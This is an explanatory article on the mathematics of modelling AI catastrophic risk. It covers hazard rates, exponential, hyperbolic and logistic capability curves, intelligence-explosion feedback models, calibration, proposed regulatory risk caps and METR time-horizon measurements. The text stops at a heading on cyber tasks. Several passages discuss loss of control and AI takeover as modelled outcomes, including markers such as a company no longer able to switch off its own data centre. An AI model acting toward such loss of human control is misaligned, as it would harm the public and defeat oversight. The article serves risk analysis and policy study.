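# Mathematical forms for modelling how AI catastrophic risk grows, and how they are calibrated

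## What a model of growing AI risk describes

A model of growing AI risk is a set of equations linking time to the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Economists, forecasters and AI policy researchers build such models to estimate how dangerous a given pace of development is, and how much a pause or a legal limit would reduce that danger. They choose a functional form, which is the type of equation (a straight line, say, or an exponential), and then set its parameters, the numbers inside the equation such as a growth rate or a ceiling. No AI catastrophe on the scale these models deal with has happened, so nobody can fit the equations to past cases. Some of the numbers come from measurements of AI systems, many come from expert judgement, and modellers choose others to keep the algebra manageable.

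### What counts as a catastrophe

"Catastrophe" covers very different events. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which could in principle begin without anybody dying. Lawmakers tend to use casualties and financial damage instead. California's law on the most capable AI models, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths (20,000 times California's casualty threshold) or more than $100 billion in damage.

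None of these is the same as human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the catastrophe from an existential outcome, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's future. To estimate the probability of an existential outcome through catastrophe, a modeller multiplies the probability of the catastrophe by the probability that the damage is permanent if it happens. With invented numbers, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 10 percent chance of permanence give 2 percent. People could also permanently lose control of their future through slow institutional change, without a catastrophe, so the modeller has to add the probability of that separately.

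The equations below also suit sudden catastrophes better than ones that build up slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, which is a single abrupt event, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a trigger causes a collapse. A modeller could still assign a probability to the trigger, but that probability would depend on all the earlier damage as well as on how capable AI is today.

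Even a sudden takeover has no clear point at which it has happened. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists candidate markers running from a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre to the death of more than a billion people. The late markers are easy to agree on, but governments may have lost the power to intervene well before then. A probability means very little unless both the event and the period are stated, and periods differ between sources. Gan counts danger only over an 18-month stretch of rapid AI progress and assumes that it then ends, while the MIT survey covers five years.

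### Hazard rate, cumulative hazard and probability

The basic quantity is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, written H. On a graph of the hazard rate against time, H is the area under the curve. The catastrophe probability P, the chance that the catastrophe happens at some time in the period, follows from H:

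P = 1 − e^(−H)

The exponential arises because the world must avoid catastrophe at every moment of the period. If the period is divided into very short slices, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in one slice is 1 minus that slice's small share of H, and the chance of avoiding it in all of them is the product of these terms. As the slices shrink, the product approaches e^(−H), so P = 1 − e^(−H).

Gan's example is a hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year. H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Adding the monthly rates would give 12 percent, which is slightly too high because a catastrophe in March rules out another in June. The same formula also gives H from P. If P is 75 percent, then e^(−H) is one quarter, so H is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

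Modellers prefer to work with the cumulative hazard H because hazards add and scale more simply than probabilities. Suppose a safety measure halves the hazard rate throughout a period that would otherwise carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. H falls from 1.39 to 0.69, and the probability P falls to 50 percent. Halving the probability directly would have given 37.5 percent.

A total probability also doesn't determine how the hazard rate changes over time. A steady hazard rate of about 7.7 percent a month produces a 75 percent probability over 18 months. So does the path in Gan's scenario, where the rate starts below half a percent a month and ends at 1.20 a month. A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it measures risk per unit of time and is not itself a probability. A rate of 1.20 a month, held for one month, gives a probability of about 70 percent.

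### Why a probability cannot keep growing exponentially

People sometimes say that AI risk is growing exponentially, meaning that it keeps doubling over equal intervals. A hazard rate could grow this way for a long time, but a probability could not, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. A probability of 2.6 percent that quadrupled every year would reach about 10 percent after one year, 42 percent after two, and 166 percent after three.

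Two invented hazard rates illustrate the difference. Both start at 0.1 percent a month, but one stays constant while the other doubles every six months. The numbers are not based on any evidence about AI.

| Years elapsed | Doubling hazard: rate reached, per month | Doubling hazard: H | Doubling hazard: P | Constant hazard: P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.026 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.130 | 12% | 2.4% |
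| 3 | 6.4% | 0.545 | 42% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 25.6% | 2.207 | 89% | 4.7% |

While H is small, P is almost equal to it, so in the doubling case P looks exponential for the first couple of years. It then falls behind exponential growth because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent, an effect statisticians call saturation. In a fifth year the hazard rate would quadruple again, but P could rise by only 11 percentage points because it was already at 89 percent. If a hazard does grow like this, total risk goes from modest to nearly certain quickly, in this case from 12 percent to 89 percent in two years.

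Actuaries have worked with hazards of this shape since the nineteenth century. An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles roughly every eight years of age, and the chance of having died by a given age climbs and then flattens towards 100 percent in the same way. Unlike people modelling AI risk, actuaries have millions of deaths to fit their curves to.

### From the calendar to a probability

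A hazard rate that simply rises with time is a shortcut, because the passage of time does not itself make AI dangerous. Most models therefore make the hazard rate depend on capability. They contain a rule for how capable AI is at each date, a rule that converts capability into a hazard rate, and the formula that converts hazard rates into a probability. These three parts differ greatly in what anyone can observe about them.

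Most of the data concern the step from time to capability. Researchers can track scores on standard tests and the computing power used in training, which Gan, drawing on earlier work, says has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. They can also try to measure the pace of research inside a company, as four staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR did over 11 weeks at the AI developer Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that progress there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models helped. Outsiders cannot check that figure because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

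Modellers then have to reduce all this to one number. Gan's capability index runs from 0, where AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An observer might recognise either endpoint, but nobody has a way to measure a value in between, such as 0.6. Modellers also have to choose a growth curve, which could be exponential, faster than exponential or levelling off.

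The evidence is much thinner for the step from capability to hazard. For deliberate misuse of AI, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers a procedure that breaks the danger into scenarios, separates the harm that AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway, and uses benchmark scores as stand-ins for the model's inputs. For biological weapons, the evidence was too thin to support a number. Loss of control is even harder to model, because a modeller has to decide whether danger builds up with each month that a capable system is in use (state hazard) or with each advance to a stronger one (step hazard), and no past event shows which is right. Gan's model also requires an estimate of how much protection a month of safety research provides, and Gan concedes that nobody has measured this in units of hazard.

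Older industries solved a version of this problem by breaking accidents down into smaller failures. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study did this for reactor accidents, giving each failure a probability and combining the probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, doubt that the method would work for AI without heavy adaptation. They point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify most failure modes in advance, whereas general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

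The last step, from hazard to probability, is arithmetic, so no experiment bears on it. The only thing to observe at this step is whether the catastrophe has happened, and its absence so far carries little information. In the invented example, a quiet first year is almost equally likely whether the hazard is doubling (97.4 percent) or constant (98.8 percent). For two quiet years the chances are 88 and 98 percent, so even those would be weak evidence. If the hazard is doubling, the catastrophe would probably happen before the record was long enough to distinguish the two curves.

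### Two meanings of calibration

Papers in this field often describe a model or scenario as "calibrated", which readers can mistake for evidence that its numbers are right. Calibrating a model means setting its parameters so that it reproduces chosen data or judgements. Gan, for instance, takes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project and scales the hazard curve until it yields 75 percent. Because the match is guaranteed, it provides no evidence that 75 percent is right, and Gan is clear that the scenario's numbers "are not estimates". *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same scenario to study agreements on AI restraint. It goes further than Gan by labelling its inputs as targets, assumptions, fitted values or implications of the model, which is more useful to readers than the word "calibrated".

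Calibration has a different meaning for forecasters. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, for example, about 70 percent of them happen. Establishing this takes a track record of many resolved questions. It would be useful to have such records for the people whose judgements go into risk models, but most of them have none on the relevant kind of question.

The closest thing to a test comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching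 gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. One such miss is weak evidence, since events with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of only 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risk, so the data do not suggest that either the more worried or the less worried participants were better judges. A modeller who wants to rely on the best forecasters' view of catastrophe therefore cannot yet use short-run scores to identify them.

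### Who uses the models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that there is no consensus on what those methods are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how AI developers mostly set limits on capability and treat them as a proxy for risk. Some proposals would tie regulation directly to probabilities. For example, *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) suggests giving AI forecasting systems access to developers' code and training runs, and letting their forecasts of dangerous events over the next one to twelve months trigger regulation.

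The most concrete example is the AI Futures Project's proposal that the US government require each leading AI company to keep the existential risk it creates below, say, 1 percent per month. Third-party assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period, and the company would comply if a weighted average of their estimates was below the limit.

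The 1 percent comes from a worked example. The group supposes that an unregulated 18-month dash to AI that outclasses top experts would carry a 75 percent chance of takeover, that the cap could reduce this to about 40 percent, and that three companies are at the frontier. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which, spread over three companies and 18 months, gives 0.95 percent per company per month. The group also thinks the United States could slow down by about a year before China caught up, and spreading the same total over 30 months would lower the rate to 0.57 percent.

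Under a limit of 1 percent a month, three companies that each ran at the limit for a year would together accumulate a hazard of 0.36, or a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold "enormously high" and compares it with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Converted to an hourly rate, 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, for a far worse outcome. The group defends the threshold on the grounds that even 1 percent might be extremely difficult to achieve while AI is changing so fast.

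It is unclear whether anyone could enforce such a cap. The proposal needs assessors who can quantify the risk, and the group notes that an existing METR risk report contains no quantitative estimates. It also expects companies to pressure the assessors. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of the whole exercise, calls on people to question the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims of catastrophe. That is a fair demand, and a written-out model at least makes it possible to meet, unlike a percentage alone.

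The cap's effect depends heavily on the shape of the risk curve. The group concedes that the early months would probably carry less risk than the later ones, so a monthly maximum would have to sit above the 1 percent average. A company whose hazard starts at 0.1 percent a month and doubles every six months would reach a 1 percent limit after about 20 months. If the hazard doubled every year, the company would reach the limit after about 40 months, and if the hazard were constant, it never would.

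## Exponential, super-exponential and levelling-off growth

In most risk models the hazard rate gets much of its shape from a growth curve for AI capability. Modellers usually write that curve as a differential equation, which gives the speed of growth at each level of capability. If A is a measure of capability and dA/dt is its rate of change over time, one equation covers the most common choices:

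dA/dt = kA^r

Here k sets the pace of growth, and the exponent r sets the strength of the feedback, or how much existing capability speeds up further growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) treats this equation as the standard model of AI systems that help build better AI systems, then examines how far the conclusions depend on it.

### One equation and its solutions

When r is 0, A grows by the same amount every month and follows the straight line A = A₀ + kt, where A₀ is the starting level. There is no feedback, because a better AI contributes no more to the next improvement than a worse one did. When r is between 0 and 1, there is some feedback, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before. For example, when r is one half, A grows roughly with the square of time.

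When r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the speed of growth. A then grows exponentially, as A = A₀e^(kt), with a constant doubling time of 0.693/k.

When r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so doubling times keep shrinking. This is super-exponential growth, and the solution is

A = [A₀^(1−r) − (r−1)kt]^(−1/(r−1))

The quantity in square brackets falls steadily and reaches zero at time t* = A₀^(1−r)/((r−1)k), when A becomes infinite. Growth that would reach infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic, and the event is called a blow-up.

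None of these curves levels off. To get one that does, a modeller subtracts a crowding term:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

While A is far below the ceiling K, the second (crowding) term is negligible and growth looks exponential. At half the ceiling the proportional growth rate has halved, and at K growth stops. The solution is the logistic curve, A = K/(1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−kt)). The crowding term can represent any limit on growth. Ord's candidates for AI include training data, the limits of silicon chips and the limits of neural networks as a method, and some of these ceilings could lie far above human ability. Adding a crowding term to a hyperbolic curve makes it rise steeply and then flatten, instead of reaching infinity in finite time.

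Every curve in the table starts at A = 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double A in six months if it stayed constant (k is about 0.1155 per month).

| Curve | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (r = 0) | 2.4 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 10.7 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 506 | 943 |
| Exponential (r = 1) | 4 | 16 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
| Hyperbolic (r = 1.1) | 4.4 | 26 | 135,000 | 1.9 quadrillion |

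After a year, only the straight line is clearly different from the other curves. The hyperbolic curve first doubles in 5.8 months, compared with six for the exponential, and each later doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last, which is hard to notice at first. By year five the hyperbolic curve is about 130 times as high as the exponential, and it goes to infinity after about 87 months.

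The blow-up date is very sensitive to the exponent, r. In this example it comes 8.66/(r−1) months after the start, which is more than 14 years for an exponent of 1.05 and about 3.6 years for an exponent of 1.2.

### Why AI research might push the exponent above 1

The usual argument for an exponent above 1 is that AI will take over AI research. Most models of this start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research effort produces new ideas:

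dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The parameter λ describes the return to adding researchers who work at the same time. If λ is below 1, doubling their number less than doubles progress, because they duplicate each other's work. β describes how much harder new ideas are to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress is slower than exponential.

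Suppose now that AI does all the research, and that A measures efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. The labour supply is then the stock of computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L gives a factor of A^λ alongside A^(1−β), and multiplying them gives A^(1+λ−β). The exponent is therefore

r = 1 + λ − β

The exponent exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β, that is, whenever the growth of the automated workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of the work. Ord points out that this is an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since the model adds more copies of an equally able researcher. Much of the literature instead uses r for the ratio λ/β, which crosses 1 when the exponent does but otherwise differs from it.

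*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, taken from earlier estimates for three areas of AI research. These give the equation an exponent of 1.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the equation continued to hold, A would become infinite less than two months later.

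These figures assume full automation with no shortage of computing power or data, and they seem fragile even under those assumptions. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ord and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, both cap λ at 1 because of duplicated work. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio of λ to β would lower the exponent to 1.28 and lengthen the 17 months to about 23. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that computing power grew quickly over the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers. However, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true figure could be higher.

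Published estimates of the ratio λ/β fall on both sides of the threshold. In Tadepalli's compilation, the central values run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. An earlier review, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), called the evidence inconclusive but hyperbolic growth plausible enough to prepare for. It also noted that holding computing power fixed makes the model conservative, since the supply of chips will probably grow.

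Tadepalli's more basic objection is that the simple model assumes enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, defined here as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Research requires all its tasks to be done, so the ones left to humans slow the whole process. Improving efficiency alone leaves this bottleneck in place, and improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks. Progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough.

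Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli makes clear that this is not a 49 percent chance of an intelligence explosion. A result near one half is expected because efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

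The exponent also need not stay constant. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when A rises by 1 percent. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r the elasticity is r at every level of A, but in their models it can change as AI takes over more of the work or runs into bottlenecks. They calculate that progress would accelerate without outside help if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent, and they think it has been increasing. This is compatible with the calculation by Chan and colleagues, which starts later, when AI does all the research.

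### Doublings that each take 10 percent less time

Some forecasters skip the research equation and specify doubling times directly. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, does this for the time horizon of AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. In the super-exponential version of the forecast, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

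If the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the first n doublings take 10D(1 − 0.9^n) in total. This total approaches 10D as n grows, so the curve reaches infinity at time 10D, which is five years if the first doubling takes six months.

| Doublings | Growth in A | Time if doublings stay at six months | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
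| 10 | about 1,000 times | 60 months | 39 months |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 120 months | 53 months |
| 30 | about 1 billion times | 180 months | 57 months |
| No limit | infinite | never | 60 months |

Growth in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before also follows the hyperbolic curve. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, and an exponent r of about 1.15 makes that factor 0.9. The percentage also affects when the curve reaches infinity, which happens after ten times the first doubling time if doublings shrink by 10 percent, and after twenty times if they shrink by 5 percent. A small change in a number that nobody can measure well therefore moves that date by years.

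Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for expecting each doubling to take less time than the last. Time horizons had doubled about every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months over 2019 to 2025, though the recent figure came from only a few data points. They also thought that for humans the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can manage a month-long project already has most of the planning skills needed for a longer one. They were not sure that this carried over to AI. Lifland gave the super-exponential form a 45 percent chance and Jurkovic 40 percent, and both put most of the remaining probability on a plain exponential.

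Lifland has since become more confident that growth is super-exponential. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, he puts the probability at about 90 percent, with a wide spread of shrinkage factors. The newer model also replaces calendar time with the logarithm of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. Lifland set the shrinkage mostly from intuitions about how hard it is to get from one task length to another, giving a little weight to the fit with past data. He says the shape of the curve is very hard to set.

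The main argument in the interview is that the time horizon must eventually become infinite. Once an AI beats the best humans at tasks of every length, no task will be long enough to push its success rate below 50 percent. An earlier footnote, in the 2025 forecast, gave a reason to doubt this. METR scores an AI on whether it completes a task, regardless of how often humans would, so if success keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite even for an AI that is better than any human. The footnote seems right about the measure as METR defines it. A finite horizon could still become enormous, but the curve would not have to head towards a blow-up.

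### Ord's test for a blow-up

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, every exponent above 1 produces a blow-up, so a modeller who chooses this form cannot have super-exponential growth without one. Ord shows that this is a side effect of the form. The argument replaces A^r with an unspecified function, f(A):

dA/dt = f(A)

Growth is super-exponential if the proportional growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit as A rises. A blow-up requires more than this. Since f(A) is the speed at level A, climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the steps from the starting level to infinity gives the time the whole climb takes:

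t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A blows up at t* if the integral is finite and f(A) stays above zero throughout. Otherwise, A stays finite. For f(A) = kA^r, the integral is finite only when r is above 1, and it then gives the same blow-up date as before.

Ord's counterexample is f(A) = A log A. The proportional growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, so A does not blow up to infinity in finite time. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential, in which the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. (The starting level A₀ has to be above 1, because at 1 the growth rate is zero.) Such an equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total grew, by picking up ideas from the others. Ord admits that the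 range between exponential growth and blow-up is narrow here. Squaring the logarithm, to give A(log A)², makes A blow up again.

A variant of this equation, dA/dt = kA(1 + 0.1 log A), shows how little early data can reveal about later growth. With natural logarithms and the same start as in the first table, A reaches 24 after two years, compared with 26 on the hyperbolic curve with an exponent of 1.1. Noisy measurements of AI capability could not distinguish the two. After five years, the variant reaches 22,000 and the hyperbolic curve 135,000. After seven, they reach 13 million and 1.9 quadrillion. The hyperbolic curve becomes infinite five months later, but the variant never does. Ord concludes that measuring the strength of feedback over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up, though it provides some evidence.

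### The time taken by one feedback loop

A differential equation treats feedback as continuous, as if each small improvement instantly helped produce the next. In practice, a person or an AI has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

If every loop takes a month, A cannot blow up, because any finite period contains a finite number of loops and each adds a finite amount. With f(A) = A², the differential equation gives a hyperbola, but in monthly steps each new A equals the old A plus its square, so A grows very fast but stays finite. Starting from 1, it reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first five loops.

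A blow-up needs infinitely many loops in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink quickly towards zero. If the loops take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and A does not blow up. If each loop takes half as long as the one before, starting from 1 month, the total is two months. Ord proves that A blows up exactly when the loop times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. Adding 1 to A on every loop is therefore enough if the loop times have a finite sum, but even multiplying A by a huge factor each time is not enough if they don't.

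In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that passes the test. In it, AI researchers double computer speeds and themselves run on the faster computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. If this pattern continued, computer speed would become infinite after four years.

Doubling times can fall because each loop brings a larger gain, even if the loops never get any quicker, so falling doubling times are not a sign of an approaching blow-up. This weakens the case for taking the end date of the shrinking-doubling form literally, since the form does not specify how long a loop takes.

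Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes the model good at research. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can now take three months or more. Developers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but nobody knows how much improvement that would give.

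A minimum loop time eventually turns the hyperbolic example into exponential growth. Suppose each loop doubles A and no loop can take less than a month. The curve with an exponent of 1.1 reaches that limit after about 72 months and 26 doublings, when A is about 67 million. From then on, A doubles every month. Ord sketches a similar course for AI: exponential growth at the pace of human research, super-exponential growth while automation shortens the loops, much faster exponential growth at machine pace, and finally a levelling-off.

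### Whether a curve that reaches infinity can be useful

An obvious objection to hyperbolic models is that they reach infinity, which no real quantity can do. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. They add that economists have checked these equations against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

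Cunningham and colleagues describe how the feedback could stop much earlier. If a piece of chip software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. If training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that one's computing power to zero would only double overall efficiency. The researchers expect AI to help with some parts of the work much more than others, and so to produce temporary growth spurts that look self-sustaining.

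Defenders of hyperbolic models mostly accept that the curve will stop fitting before it reaches infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, and compares the hyperbola to the exponential, which describes the start of many processes well even though they all eventually slow down. A hyperbola might fit for only a few years and still cover a very large range of capability. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) makes the same defence, citing a model of world population growth that worked over a limited interval.

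The defence is sound, but how much it helps a risk modeller depends on the capability level at which danger begins. In the example with an exponent of 1.1, A reaches 1,000 after 43 months. That is less than halfway through the doublings that occur before a one-month loop limit becomes binding, so the curve could be a reasonable guide up to that point. A passes a billion after about 76 months, and growth from there to infinity takes only another 11. A modeller who sets the dangerous level at a billion therefore gets nearly the same date as one who sets it at a trillion or higher. The AXRP interviewer noticed the same effect in AI 2027, where raising the bar for a superhuman coder a thousandfold near the blow-up hardly delays its arrival. The forecast then looks robust to disagreement about the threshold, but only because it relies on the part of the curve most likely to be wrong.

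Some measures can reach infinity without implying unlimited capability. If A is the average time an AI works before making a mistake, an infinite value means that it makes no mistakes, which is 100 percent on a reliability scale. Ord sees METR's time horizon as roughly this kind of measure. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in the test, but might still be poor at learning from few examples or at creative work. Changing the scale can also change the apparent type of growth. An exponential becomes a straight line when a modeller plots the logarithm of A, but a hyperbola plotted this way still reaches infinity on the same date.

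Progress can be dangerously fast without following any of the more extreme curves. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

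## Capability measurements used as a guide to growing danger

People who want to know how fast the danger from AI is growing mostly measure what AI systems can do. They track the length of the software or hacking tasks an AI can complete, combined scores from many benchmarks, and how accurately a model predicts text. All of these show fast progress in 2026, but they give different dates for when it sped up, and none of them measures danger.

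### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. AI agents often had the skills for each step of a job but failed to carry out many steps in a row, so METR measured how long a job they could finish.

Version 1.1 of the test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR assigns each task a length. METR times software engineers on the task, typically over about four attempts in total, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the 29 percent of tasks with no valid timings, METR used an expert's estimate.

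The AIs then attempt the tasks repeatedly, without help. The time an AI takes does not count, only whether it succeeds. METR fits a logistic curve to each AI's results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects the AI's overall ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50 percent the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β).

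With invented values of 5 for α and 0.6 for β, the 50 percent horizon is 322 minutes, or a little over five hours. Requiring an 80 percent chance of success makes the left side 1.39 and reduces the same AI's horizon to 65 minutes.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading AIs on a logarithmic axis against their release dates and draws a straight line through them. The slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not build in the exponential growth on the chart.

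With version 1.1, METR again found a doubling time of about seven months (196 days) for 2019 to 2025, but only 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024 onwards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates from METR's results that 80 percent horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. This pattern could come from super-exponential growth, or from exponential growth that changed pace once.

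The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although it measured mostly the same AIs. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

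METR added the last point to the original plot in May 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor plot that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

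The new version also includes work that calls for judgement, on which the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why the newest points are the least certain

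METR needs some tasks that the AI can do and some that it can't to locate its horizon. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, a ceiling effect that left METR with little basis for setting an upper limit on the model's horizon. Version 1.1 of the suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of them.

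*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. This is a serious problem for choosing a growth curve, because exponential and super-exponential curves differ most for recent models.

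Time horizon estimates also depend on the statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tries reasonable alternatives and finds that most of them lower the recent 50 percent horizons, while often raising the 80 percent ones. In early 2026, readers of the forum post *METR Time Horizons* asked why the 50 percent horizons had recently pulled away from the 80 percent ones, after years in which the two moved together. The fitting method may explain some of that gap.

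Benchmark tasks are also neater than real work, since they are self-contained and easy to score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates for research tasks inside the company. In October 2026, agents succeeded on their own at 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. Progress was fast by this measure too, but success fell below one half on tasks that would take a person a few hours, compared with about a week for METR's tasks. Success also varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

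### Time horizons for cyber tasks

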